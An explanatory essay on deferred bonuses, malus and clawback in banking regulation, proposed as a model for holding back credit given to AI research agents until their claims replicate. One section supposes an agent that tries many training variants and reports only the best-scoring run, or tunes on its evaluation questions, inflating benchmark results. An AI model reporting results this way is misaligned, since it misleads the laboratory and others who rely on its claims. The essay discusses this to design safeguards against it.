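# Deferred bonuses and clawback rules in banking as models for escrowed research credit

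## Why banks hold back bonuses and what holding back research credit means

Banks pay deferred bonuses years after the work that earned them. Since the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators in many countries have required banks to defer part of what they pay their most important risk-takers, and to cancel or recover the money if losses or misconduct come to light. These rules address the fact that a trade can look profitable in the year a trader makes it and turn out badly long afterwards. Similarly, a research result can look good when an AI system reports it and fail when someone repeats the work. A laboratory could hold back part of the system's reward until the result passes a check, and the banking rules are one possible guide to how long to wait and what to do if the check fails.

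### A bonus now, a loss later

Bankers earn a fixed salary and *variable pay*, which depends on performance and is usually a yearly bonus. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) describes how, before the crisis, firms sometimes counted the revenue they expected from a complex product in later years as profit for the current year. The employee collected a bonus based on the forecast, and shareholders carried the risk that it was wrong. Bonuses also rose more in good years than they fell in bad ones.

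Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, argued in the World Bank blog post *Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* that bondholders and the government, as guarantor of deposits, stood to lose alongside shareholders, but that executives' pay did not depend on bondholders' or the government's losses. Economists call this *risk-shifting*: taking risks whose gains go to the decision-maker and whose losses fall largely on others. A trader can shift risk onto the bank's shareholders, and the shareholders can shift it onto the bank's lenders and the taxpayer. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp base the case for regulation on the shareholders' risk-shifting in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. Shareholders who expect a bailout can finance risky projects with cheap debt, so they write contracts that reward their staff for taking too much risk.

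Suppose a bank awards a trader 100 for 2026, pays 60 at once and holds 40 until 2030. Holding back the 40 is *deferral*. In 2030 the 40 *vests*, meaning it becomes the trader's property. Cancelling or cutting the 40 before then is *malus*. Demanding back the 60, or the 40 after it has vested, is *clawback*. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, in *Does the bonus cap work?*, also separate malus from clawback at the moment of payment. The distinction matters in practice because a bank that applies malus still has the money, while a bank that claws back has to get it from someone who may have spent it.

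### A trade that loses money and pays a bonus

A trader might sell insurance against a rare event. Buyers pay the bank 10 a year whatever happens, and each year there is a 10% chance that the event occurs and costs the bank 150. The bank therefore pays out 15 and loses 5 in an average year, but in nine years out of ten its accounts show a profit of 10.

Suppose the trader receives 20% of each year's profit and no share of any loss. The trader collects 2 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 a year, for a trade that loses the bank an average of 5 a year before the bonus. If the trader also had to cover 20% of the net loss in a bad year (28 out of 140), the trade would cost the trader an average of 1 a year, and a sensible trader would not make it. That contract is ruled out by *limited liability*, which here means a cap on what a decision-maker can lose. For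 an employee, the cap is usually the pay not yet received.

Suppose instead that the bank holds each bonus for four more years while the position stays open, and cancels it if the event occurs in that time. The trader's chance of receiving each held bonus is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the average value of the bonus falls from 1.8 to about 1.18 a year.

That is still more than zero, so the trader still profits from a position that loses the bank money. But holding back bonuses can make a safer trade more attractive. A safe trade that earned the bank 7 a year would bring the trader 1.4. That is less than the 1.8 from selling the insurance when the bank pays bonuses at once, but more than the 1.18 when the bank holds every bonus for four years. The trader's impatience does not change this ranking, because the wait is equally long for either bonus. The penalty is still small compared with the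 damage, though. When the event happens, the trader forfeits four held bonuses worth 8 in all, and the bank pays 150.

The Swiss bank UBS held a position roughly like this. It kept on its own books the top slices of bundled mortgage debt, which had the highest credit rating and a very low yield. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS meant to fund them cheaply, hedge the small risk that seemed to remain and book the return immediately. The yield was so low that the trade was worth doing only in bulk, and the holding reached about $50 billion before the market turned. One kind of hedge covered only the first 2–4% of losses. UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on the holding.

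Unlike the trader in the example, the people at UBS seem not to have known the odds. The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken on incalculable risks just to raise their bonuses, and concluded that they had trusted the bank's risk controls. UBS itself listed a pay structure that encouraged risky deals among the main causes of its losses, AFP reported in *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). Both accounts can be true, because a bonus scheme can reward a bad trade that everyone involved believes is good.

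### The principles of 2009

The present rules go back to the Forum's nine principles, dated 2 April 2009. The Forum, which brought together national financial authorities, became the Financial Stability Board that month. G20 leaders endorsed the principles at their London summit, as the Swiss National Bank noted in *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). In September they endorsed implementation standards in Pittsburgh, according to the Financial Stability Board. National laws then turned the principles and standards into binding requirements on how much to defer and for how long.

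Three of the principles concern the board's control of pay, the next four cover the economics of pay, and the last two concern supervision and disclosure. To explain the economics, the Financial Stability Forum gave the example of two employees who bring in the same profit this year, and whom many banks would have paid the same. One is a trader who ends every day with no open positions. The other makes long-term loans that earn fees immediately but can go bad at any time before they are repaid.

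A bank can correct for this in advance by reducing the lender's bonus to reflect the risk of the loans, or it can wait and let the bonus depend on how the loans turn out. The Forum wanted both because neither is enough alone. Risk measures miss some risks, and an employee whose bonus is adjusted only for measured risk will drift towards the risks that are missed. Waiting fails when losses are large but rare, especially with people who expect to leave soon. In the insurance trade above, about two in three bonuses still pay out after a four-year wait, even though the position loses money on average.

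To make employees wait for their bonuses, the Forum proposed that banks put some or all of a year's bonus, cash as well as shares, into "the equivalent of an escrow account". *Escrow* keeps money or property out of the recipient's reach until someone has met an agreed condition. The bank would reverse the award if the firm did badly, or if the particular risks the employee took that year turned out badly. The Forum called this reversal a clawback, but the later term is malus, because the employee does not yet have the money. The Forum also explained that banks' existing share awards were not enough, because employees normally forfeited unvested shares only by leaving the firm. An employee whose trade went wrong therefore lost money only through a fall in the share price, which most staff thought they could barely influence. A new employer could also undo even a well-designed escrow by compensating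 a recruit for the bonuses left behind.

The Forum blamed pay only in part, calling it "one factor among many". Its evidence included surveys in which over 80% of market participants thought that pay practices had helped risks to build up. The surveys measured opinion, and economists were soon arguing over whether the data supported that opinion.

### Did pay cause the crisis?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested the idea on 95 large US banks. They compared what each chief executive stood to gain or lose from the bank's share price at the end of 2006 with the returns on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if badly designed incentives were to blame. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with returns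 9.6 percentage points lower, after controlling for the bank's size, valuation and earlier returns. Large cash bonuses were also associated with poor returns, but not after controlling for size and valuation.

They also checked whether the chief executives had sold their shares before the crash. More than three-quarters reported no sales over the two years. The average loss on shares was about $31 million, and the median about $5 million. They concluded that the bankers had taken risks they believed to be good for shareholders and themselves, because people who saw the crash coming would have sold.

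Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, responded by counting executives' gains and losses over a longer period at two banks that collapsed, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper from the share price's peak in early 2007. But between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took out about $1 billion. Their holdings in 2000 had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million respectively. Both teams therefore made large net gains, while anyone who held the shares throughout lost most of their investment. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses.

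The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse. They argue that the pay gave executives a reason to tolerate a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date, but concede that this does not prove anyone acted on that reason. Bebchuk later added, in the World Bank post, that comparing banks will understate the effect of pay if nearly all of them paid in the same short-sighted way. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim very hard to test on pre-crisis data.

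Another problem with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's measure is that a large shareholding ties a chief executive to the shareholders, who may themselves gain from risk-shifting in a bank that runs mostly on borrowed money. Consistent with this, Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*, found that chief executives with more exposure to the share price ran firms that failed more often, but only where the firm was heavily in debt. Kogut and Harnal, with data on 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008, found that pay in shares and options raised the probability of default and that cash bonuses lowered it. This finding casts doubt on the view that cash bonuses were to blame, and on the regulators' aim of having banks pay more of the bonus in shares.

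Most of this evidence concerns chief executives, but the rules also cover *material risk takers*, the employees whose decisions can materially affect a bank's risk. *Incentive pay and bank risk-taking* (Efing, Hau and colleagues, 2015) examined pay on the trading side, using payroll records from 67 Austrian, German and Swiss banks. Heavier use of bonuses was associated with higher and more volatile trading income, especially in 2003–2007. There is therefore decent evidence that pay and risk moved together, but much weaker evidence that pay caused the crisis. Deferral could still be justified, because holding back bonuses could deter bankers who understood the risks, and even if they did not and it deterred very little, the banks would at least have kept the money.

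### The same arrangement for research

A *research agent* is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with little human direction. *Research credit* is what the agent or its operator receives for a claim, such as computing time, a budget, a better rating or the numerical reward that shapes a model in training. *Replication* is an independent repetition of a study to see whether its result holds. *Escrowed research credit* is credit that a laboratory holds back until a claim has passed later checks. The agent or its operator forfeits the credit if the claim fails.

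Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a training method and scores each on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. None is better than the existing method, but chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the true level. The agent reports that run, and the laboratory credits it with an improvement. With 100 variants, the best would average about 2.5 points above the true level, so an agent that receives credit on the day it reports can earn more by trying more variants and reporting the best. Someone who repeats the winning run from fresh random starting points should expect no gain. Similarly, if the agent tunes its settings on the same questions used to evaluate it, some or all of the improvement vanishes when someone repeats the work with new questions. As at UBS, this can happen without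 anyone intending it.

The two cases clearly match in that the decisive information comes late and early payment rewards whatever looks good early. Any further parallel between bankers and machines is an inference that needs its own evidence. Someone would have to show that holding back credit changes what a research agent does. A banker can read the rules and worry about losing a bonus years later, but a model in training learns from a forfeited reward only if the forfeit feeds back into its training or its operator reacts to it. The forfeit would also have to fall on whoever could have been more careful, which may be the operator who set the task. Finally, failures would have to be discovered. A trader's loss appears even if nobody looks for it, but a false research claim can stand for years unless somebody pays to repeat the work.

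## What the deferral and clawback rules require

The implementation standards that G20 leaders endorsed in Pittsburgh in 2009 contained most of the numbers in today's rules. Banks were to defer 40–60% of the variable pay of senior managers and material risk takers for at least three years, and a larger share for the highest paid. The deferred part could vest no faster than *pro rata* (in equal yearly parts). More than half of all variable pay was to come in shares or similar instruments, which lose value when the bank does badly. The EU and the UK wrote stricter versions of these terms into law. The US adopted a rule for recovering executives' pay after accounting errors, and its regulators spent more than a decade trying to agree on a deferral rule for banks.

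The terms in the table are minimums, and a bank can set stricter ones. The two UK rows show the terms for well-paid senior managers, such as a chief executive or finance director. The last row is a proposal.

| Rules | Share deferred | Minimum period | Fastest vesting | Form of payment | Period open to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 94 and guidelines | 40%, or 60% of particularly high awards | 4 years; 5 for directors and senior managers of significant banks | Equal yearly parts from the first year | At least half in instruments | At least the deferral period plus the retention period |
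| UK, before October 2025 | 40%, or 60% of the whole award from £500,000 | 7 years | Nothing for 3 years, then equal yearly parts | At least half in instruments, in both the immediate and the deferred part | 7 years from award, extendable to 10 |
| UK, since October 2025 | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest | 4 years | Equal yearly parts from the first year | At least half in instruments overall | 7 years from award, extendable to 10 |
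| US, Rule 10D-1 (all listed companies) | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Pay received in the 3 financial years before a restatement |
| US, section 956 proposal (senior executives of the largest institutions) | 60% | 4 years | Equal yearly parts from the first year | Substantial amounts of both deferred cash and shares | 7 years from vesting |

### The European Union

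Article 94 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers the variable pay of material risk takers. A bank must defer at least 40% of this pay, or at least 60% if the amount is "particularly high". The deferral must last at least four years, or five for directors and senior managers of significant banks. At least half of the variable pay must come in instruments. The bank must be able to cancel or recover up to 100% of the variable pay through malus or clawback, but it decides how much to take in a given case. Small banks are exempt from deferral and payment in instruments, and so are staff whose variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay.

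The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, set out the detailed rules in its 2021 *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD*, which still apply. National supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they do not, and the EBA last updated its table of national compliance in May 2026. A banker who receives shares must usually keep them for a further year after they vest, called a *retention period*. Banks may not pay dividends or interest on deferred instruments. The directive sets no separate number of years for clawback, but the guidelines require the period for malus and clawback to cover at least the deferral and retention periods. A director with a five-year deferral and a one-year retention period can therefore lose pay this way for about six years.

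These terms may change soon. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) announced that the Commission was assessing "possible adjustments" to the pay rules for material risk takers. The Commission cited the global market for skilled staff and the burden and complexity of the present rules, but it still wanted to avoid pay that encourages excessive risk-taking. It plans to propose its wider package of banking measures in the first quarter of 2027 and has not yet proposed new percentages or periods for deferral.

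### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the EU's rules after Brexit and had stricter terms of its own for senior managers. Higher-paid senior managers, those with total pay above £500,000 or a bonus of more than a third of their pay, received none of their deferred bonus for the first three years and waited seven years for the last of it. A retention period of 6 to 12 months on the shares brought the full wait to about eight years. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Further relaxation of UK bankers' remuneration rules* (2024) called the seven years a significant outlier against periods of three to five years.

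The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority share responsibility for these rules. They first proposed deferring bonuses for five years for senior managers and four for other material risk takers. After receiving twenty responses to their consultation, they settled on four years for both groups. In *Remuneration Reform* (2025), the PRA justified the choice partly with internal data on how quickly bad outcomes come to light, but also with the aims of matching other countries and helping UK banks to recruit. Because those aims also influenced the choice, anyone using the four-year figure for another purpose should not treat it as the regulators' best estimate of how long a bad decision takes to surface.

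The reform also removed a jump in the share that banks had to defer. Under the old rules, banks had to defer 40% of a bonus just under £500,000, or about £200,000, but 60% of a bonus of exactly £500,000, or £300,000. Banks now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of only the amount above that.

The clawback period for senior managers did not shrink along with the deferral period. According to the PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), which explains how the regulator expects banks to apply the rules, a bank must be able to recover a well-paid risk taker's bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. For a senior manager, the bank can extend this to at least ten years if the bank or a regulator has opened an investigation that might lead to clawback. The bank must notify the manager of the extension before the seven years end.

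When the Bank of England introduced the seven-year period in 2014, some respondents warned that adding clawback to deferral would discourage banks from choosing long deferral periods. The final rule therefore set a single period, starting on the date of the award, that covers malus before vesting and clawback afterwards. This lets a bank hold the money for longer without extending the banker's total exposure. If the seven years started at vesting, each extra year of deferral would extend that exposure by a year.

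*UK bankers' remuneration reform*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, pointed out that some lower-paid risk takers did get shorter clawback periods. For example, a manager might earn £600,000, of which £190,000 is bonus. Under the old rules this manager was classed as higher-paid, so the bank had to defer part of the bonus for four to seven years, depending on the role, and keep all of it open to clawback for seven. The new rules exempt anyone whose total pay is at most £660,000 and whose bonus is at most 33% of that total. The bank can now pay the whole £190,000 at once and need only keep it open to clawback for one year. If the bank still chooses to defer some of the bonus, that part stays open to clawback for five years. The exemption therefore weakens both protections when a bank does not defer, because the clawback period is also shorter.

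Banks must apply the new rules to performance years that begin after 16 October 2025, or from 1 January 2026 if they use the calendar year. They could use the new deferral terms earlier, including for bonuses already awarded but not yet paid. A manager who accepted a bonus on a seven-year schedule could therefore receive it in four years. The PRA (2025) did not extend this option to its amended clawback periods, so older awards keep the longer periods.

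### A £1 million bonus under the old and new rules

Suppose a bank awards a senior manager a bonus of £1 million and applies the minimum terms. Under the old rules, the bank would have deferred 60% of the whole bonus, or £600,000, and paid the rest at once. The deferred part would have vested in five equal parts of £120,000, one on each anniversary from the third to the seventh. Under the new rules, the bank defers 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). The total, £468,000, vests in four equal parts of £117,000.

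| Time since award | Vests under the old rules | Vests under the new rules | Still unvested, old | Still unvested, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | £400,000 | £532,000 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £0 | £117,000 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £0 | £117,000 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £120,000 | £117,000 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £120,000 | £117,000 | £360,000 | £0 |
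| 5 years | £120,000 | £0 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 years | £120,000 | £0 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 years | £120,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The change from seven years to four understates the effect. Averaged over the whole £1 million, including the part paid immediately, the wait falls from three years to about 14 months. If an EU bank deferred 60% of the same bonus over five years, with equal parts vesting from the first anniversary, the average wait would be about 22 months, so the UK has gone from stricter than the EU minimum to looser.

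"Four-year deferral" is also slightly misleading, because only £117,000 of the £1 million is deferred for the full four years. If a problem emerges three and a half years after the award, the bank can cancel only that £117,000 of the bonus. Under the old rules it could have cancelled £480,000.

The PRA, however, allows a bank to cut any unvested award, even one for a different year from the misconduct or failure. Under the old rules, a manager who received a £1 million bonus every year would have had £3 million unvested and at stake just after each award, once seven years of awards had built up. Under the new rules, the same bonuses would leave £1.17 million at stake, 61% less.

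Clawback still lets the bank demand the whole £1 million back between the fourth and seventh anniversaries if the grounds are met. But the bank no longer holds any of the money, whereas under the old schedule it would have held £360,000 after the fourth anniversary. The reform has therefore moved much of the later protection from malus to clawback.

The cash the manager can receive immediately has grown even more. The old rules required half of each part of the bonus, immediate and deferred, to be in instruments such as shares, so the manager received £200,000 in cash and £200,000 in shares at once. Now the requirement applies only to the bonus as a whole. The bank can pay £500,000 in cash and £32,000 in shares immediately, and defer £468,000 entirely in shares. The manager must normally keep the £32,000 in shares for a year but can sell the deferred shares as soon as they vest. Banks may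 also now pay dividends or interest on deferred pay, so the manager loses less by waiting.

The PRA argued that deferring more of a bonus in shares ties the bonus more closely to the bank's performance. This argument is stronger for a chief executive than for a trader, whose losses may barely move the share price. The bank has to use malus to make the trader's award reflect those losses.

### Protecting the deferred money

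A banker could undo the effect of deferral by buying insurance that pays out whenever the bank cuts the bonus, and so collect the same amount whatever happened. The UK rules therefore require banks to make employees promise not to use such hedges, and EU law contains a similar ban.

The UK rules also cover *buy-outs*, in which a new employer replaces the deferred bonuses a recruit left behind. The PRA expects the replacement award to vest no faster than the original. If the old employer later decides the banker should lose some of the money, the new employer must carry out that decision and is not supposed to judge the case again. This answers the Forum's worry about recruiters, at least for moves between the larger UK banks. Small banks are exempt from the buy-out rules, as they are from deferral, malus and clawback.

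Investigations can outlast the deferral period. The PRA expects a bank to freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a reduction, until the bank has reached a decision and told the person. The regulators relied on this when they cut the deferral period, because a freeze can allow the bank to reduce an award after its normal vesting date. However, a freeze helps only if someone suspects a problem before that date.

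### The United States

Rule 10D-1 implements part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule in October 2022, and the stock exchanges' matching standards took effect a year later. The rule applies to the executive officers of almost all listed companies, whether or not they are banks. If a company has to correct materially wrong accounts, it must recover any incentive pay that the executives would not have received on the correct figures.

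Say a chief executive receives $1 million under a formula based on profit, and the corrected profit would have produced only $600,000. The company must recover $400,000, even if the chief executive has already paid tax on it and had nothing to do with the error. It may not insure or reimburse the executive for the loss. The duty covers pay received in the three financial years before the company had to make the correction. It does not cover bonuses that the board awards entirely at its discretion, or shares that vest only with time.

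Before the SEC finished its rule, a National Law Review article compared it with the UK's plans. The British clawback period lasts seven years from each award, while the American one covers the three years before a restatement. The article also noted that the SEC would not expect a company to try to recover money if the attempt would cost more than the amount at stake, and the final rule kept a version of that exception.

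The rule's trigger is clear but narrow. It applies when a company has to restate its accounts, and nobody needs to decide who was to blame. But a bank that makes a bad trade and correctly reports the loss has nothing to restate, so losses like those of UBS in 2007 would not trigger the rule by themselves, however large the bonuses the trades had earned. The rule deals only with performance that was measured wrongly, while deferral also deals with performance that the bank measured correctly at the time but that later turned out badly.

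Section 956 of the same act was supposed to cover that second problem at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. It required six federal agencies to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016. The 2016 version would have required institutions with at least $250 billion in assets to defer 60% of senior executives' yearly incentive pay for four years, and 50% for other significant risk-takers. It would also have kept the pay open to clawback for seven years after vesting, so the last part of a four-year award would have been at risk for eleven years.

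In 2024 some of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and a joint rule needs all six. By the end of that year, more than 14 years after the act became law, the agencies had not issued a final rule. Until they do, section 956 sets no minimum share of bonuses that banks must defer and no minimum deferral period.

### The bonus cap

Since 2014, Article 94 has also capped a material risk taker's variable pay in the EU at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Under the PRA's former version of the rule, shareholder approval required 66% of the shares represented at the meeting, or 75% if fewer than half of the bank's shares were represented. Banks could also count up to a quarter of a bonus at a discount towards the cap if they paid that part in instruments and deferred it for at least five years, which gave them a small reason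 to defer for longer.

A bonus cap reduces what a banker can gain from a successful gamble, whether or not anyone ever discovers the risk. Deferral leaves the possible gain unchanged but makes it depend on later events, so it works only if the loss appears while the bonus can still be withheld or clawed back. In principle, a cap could therefore discourage bankers from risking the kind of rare disaster that usually happens after a four-year deferral has ended.

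The weakness of a bonus cap is that a bank can raise salaries to make up the difference. Suppose a trader would otherwise earn a salary of £250,000 and a bonus of £750,000. If bonuses were capped at 100% of salary, the bank could offer £500,000 of each and keep total pay at £1 million. The trader would have less to gain from a good year. But the amount open to malus or clawback would fall from £750,000 to £500,000, and under the present UK formula the deferred part would fall from £318,000 to £200,000. The bank would also have to pay the higher salary even in years when it loses money.

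The UK removed its bonus cap on 31 October 2023. Banks there must still set a suitable ratio of variable to fixed pay for each group of staff, high enough to cover the largest bonus they might award in the best possible year. The PRA (2025) hopes that shorter deferral will also encourage banks to move pay from salaries back into bonuses, which they can cut when things go wrong. The EU still has its cap, but the Commission's review of the pay rules covers "unintended effects on pay structures", which could include the shift towards higher salaries.

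## How long to wait before paying

The longer a bank holds back a bonus, the more it learns about the work that earned it, but the less the bonus is worth to the person waiting. Hoffmann and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically in 2022. They first worked out when a bank would choose to pay without regulation, and then what happens when a regulator makes it pay later.

### One decision and one bonus

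In the model, a bank manager decides once, at the start, how much care to take over the bank's risks. The bank cannot observe this choice. Care takes effort, and each extra unit takes more than the last. More care lowers the bank's failure rate at every later date, but a careless manager's bank can survive for years by luck. Survival is therefore weak evidence of care at first and becomes stronger the longer the bank lasts.

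The manager has limited liability, so the worst the bank can do is withhold the bonus. The manager is also impatient, with a discount rate that exceeds the bank's by δ. If δ is 25% a year, a payment that costs the bank 1 in today's money is worth about 0.78 to the manager if it arrives in one year and 0.37 if it arrives in four. Impatience matters here because the manager is paid only after doing the work, whereas it made no difference in the earlier example of the insurance trade.

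The bank and the manager are both risk-neutral, so when the manager has no better offer elsewhere, the cheapest contract is a single bonus that the bank pays on a date T only if it has survived until then. No outcome is better evidence of care than survival, so a bonus tied to anything else would buy less care for the same money.

To find the best T, let S(t) be the probability that the bank survives to date t, and let *a* be the amount of care. Hoffmann and colleagues define the *informativeness* of survival as

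I(t) = ∂ log S(t) / ∂a,

which is the percentage by which a little more care raises the chance of surviving to t. It starts at zero, because every bank survives its first instant, and it rises with time.

Suppose the bonus is worth B to the manager today, after allowing for the wait and the chance of failure. A little more care raises B by the same percentage as it raises the chance of survival, so the manager gains B × I(T). The manager will keep adding care until this gain equals the cost of a little more effort, c′. To get a given amount of care, the bank must therefore offer a bonus worth B = c′ / I(T). The bonus costs the bank more than B, because the bank discounts the future less than the manager does:

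cost to the bank = c′ × e^(δT) / I(T).

Waiting longer raises both I(T) and e^(δT). Since e^(δT) grows at a steady rate of δ a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as I(T) grows faster than that. The best time to pay is when the growth rate of I(T) has fallen to δ.

### Four years at 25%

In the simplest case, the bank's failure rate is constant. If that rate is 1/a, where *a* is the bank's expected life, then S(t) = e^(−t/a) and I(t) = t/a². (The paper prints t/a, but the error does not affect the best payment date.) Because I(t) is proportional to t, it grows at a rate of 1/t, which is 100% a year at the end of the first year, 50% at the end of the second and 25% at the end of the fourth. The best wait is therefore 1/δ, or four years if δ is 25%.

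The table shows how much it costs to get a manager to take the same care when the wait for the bonus varies. Costs are multiples of the value that the bonus must have to the manager if the wait is one year.

| Wait | Value the manager needs (1/T) | Cost to the bank per unit of value | Total cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
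| 4 years | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 3.49 | 0.70 |
| 7 years | 0.14 | 5.75 | 0.82 |
| 8 years | 0.13 | 7.39 | 0.92 |

Costs barely change between a three-year wait and a five-year wait, so a bank that misjudges the best date by a year loses less than 4%. Paying three years too early costs a bank 89% more than paying at the best date, compared with 21% more for paying three years too late.

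The best length of time to wait before paying a bonus does not depend on how long the bank is expected to last. A bank expected to last 10 years and one expected to last 100 should both wait four years. When failure is rarer, the manager needs a bigger bonus to work as hard at preventing it, but each extra year of waiting still improves the evidence by the same percentage.

The four-year answer depends heavily on the assumed δ of 25%. With δ at 10%, the best wait is ten years, and with δ at 50% it is two. Hoffmann and colleagues do not estimate δ. One of their illustrations uses a value of 3, which would mean a wait of four months if time were measured in years. The worked example therefore matches the four years in the present UK rules only by coincidence.

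### When the manager has other offers

The contract so far pays the manager just enough to make care worthwhile, and a manager with a good offer from another employer might turn it down. Suppose, in the units of the table, that the manager will accept only a package worth 0.5. The bank could promise the four-year bonus, worth 0.25 to the manager, and add 0.25 in salary at the start, for a total cost of 0.68 + 0.25 = 0.93. If it instead put the whole 0.5 into a bonus, a two-year wait would be enough to get the same care, and the cost would be 0.82.

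A good outside offer therefore shortens the best wait. If the offer is worth U and the effort costs the manager c, the bank pays at the date T when I(T) = c′ / (U + c). A bank may pay bonuses early just because its managers are expensive, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that early bonuses don't necessarily mean the bank is encouraging recklessness.

A bank that wants a manager to take more care can increase the bonus, lengthen the wait before paying it, or do both. But when the manager has an outside offer, the market has already set the value of the package, so the cheapest option is to lengthen the wait.

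### When a regulator makes banks wait longer

Keeping a bonus at risk for longer does not always make a manager more careful, even if nothing else in the contract changes. Suppose the market interest rate is 3%, δ is 25% and the bank has a 5% chance of failing each year. A bonus of fixed size then has the strongest effect on care after a wait of 1/(0.03 + 0.25 + 0.05), or about three years. Beyond that, the bonus loses value to the manager faster than the evidence improves.

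The rest of the contract will change, however, because shareholders write it. They expect a bailout if the bank fails, so they want less care than is best for society. A rule about payment dates changes what each level of care costs them but leaves that preference intact. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the extra cost as a tax on the employer, although it raises no revenue. Shareholders will pay for more care only if the rule makes carelessness relatively more expensive.

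If shareholders would pay a careless manager after one year and a careful one after three, a three-year minimum encourages care because it makes the careless manager's contract more expensive without changing the cost of the careful manager's. In general, a small increase in the required wait raises care only if shareholders would have paid a more careful manager later anyway.

With good outside offers, this condition always holds. The manager who needs a package worth 0.5, for example, receives it as a two-year bonus. If a regulator makes the bank wait slightly longer, a bonus worth 0.5 will induce slightly more care than the shareholders wanted. They could return to the old level by replacing some of the bonus with salary, but they accept the extra care because they lose almost nothing from a small amount of it. As the minimum wait rises, they lose more from the unwanted care. At four years,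 a bonus worth 0.5 gives the manager twice the original incentive. At some point shareholders prefer to move part of the package into salary, and further increases in the wait eventually reduce care.

With weak outside offers, the result depends on the timing of failures. If the failure rate is constant, the best wait is four years however much care the shareholders want. A minimum of eight years then raises the cost of every level of care by 36%. This adds more to the cost of higher levels of care, which were already more expensive, so shareholders pay for less care. A slightly longer wait can help if the effect of care on the failure rate grows over time, but even a small increase does harm if the effect fades, at least for the family of failure patterns that Hoffmann and colleagues examine.

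Very long waits reduce care in every case, because any bonus then costs the bank so much, relative to its value to the manager, that shareholders stop paying for care. The model does not specify how many years count as "very long", because that depends on δ and on everything else that determines the bank's own choice.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a single deferral period for traders, managers and chief executives is bound to backfire for some of them. Traders can often leave for hedge funds, which the rules do not cover, so a moderate wait should work for them. A bank executive's best alternative may be a job at another bank under the same rules. The rules reduce the value of that job too, which weakens their effect. By this reasoning, the UK was wrong to replace its different minimums with a single four-year minimum in 2025, although banks may still set longer periods for particular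 staff.

### Clawback and base pay

The model also implies that a clawback requirement for bonuses adds nothing to a deferral requirement. Hoffmann and colleagues use "clawback" here to mean cancelling a bonus that the bank has not yet paid, which is known as malus under the UK rules. A bank that has to wait four years to pay will use the evidence from those years without a regulator telling it to. Recovering money after payment has no role in the model, because the impatient manager has already spent it.

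Shareholders can also respond to rules strict enough to bother them by raising base pay, which a clawback rule for bonuses does not cover. Extending the rule to base pay would prevent this. The regulator would then set the date of all the manager's pay and make all of it depend on survival, while the outside offer would set its value. Shareholders could no longer write a contract for low care that the manager would accept. Hoffmann and colleagues find that such a rule could produce the best level of care achievable when care is hidden, provided that the manager's outside offers are good enough and the regulator picks the right date. UK regulators considered extending clawback to salaries in 2015 but did not adopt the idea.

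In the model, capping bonuses works poorly because getting managers to take more care generally requires a bigger bonus. Hoffmann and colleagues would prefer regulators to start with capital rules, which make shareholders fund more of the bank with their own money. Shareholders with more to lose will want managers to take more care and will write contracts that encourage it. They are also likely to know better than a regulator when a particular manager's mistakes would show up. Where capital rules are weak, moderate bonus deferral can partly make up for this.

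### What the results depend on

The finding that very long waits backfire rests on the fewest assumptions. It holds for any pattern of failures in the model and for any outside offer, but it requires that taking care is a burden to the manager and that shareholders remain free to pay for less care.

The single payment date depends on the manager being indifferent to risk. A manager who dislikes risk would want the money spread over several dates, with less of it tied to one outcome. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a minimum wait would still act as a tax, and that its effect would still depend on how late the bank would have paid anyway and how large a bonus it needs. If the manager were indifferent to risk and as patient as the bank, waiting would have no cost, and the bank should wait until there was nothing left to learn.

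In the model, the manager can determine whether the whole bank survives. That reasonably describes a chief executive, but most material risk takers have little such influence. For a trader, the evidence would have to be the results of the trader's own positions, and I(t) would have to measure how quickly those results show whether the trader was careful.

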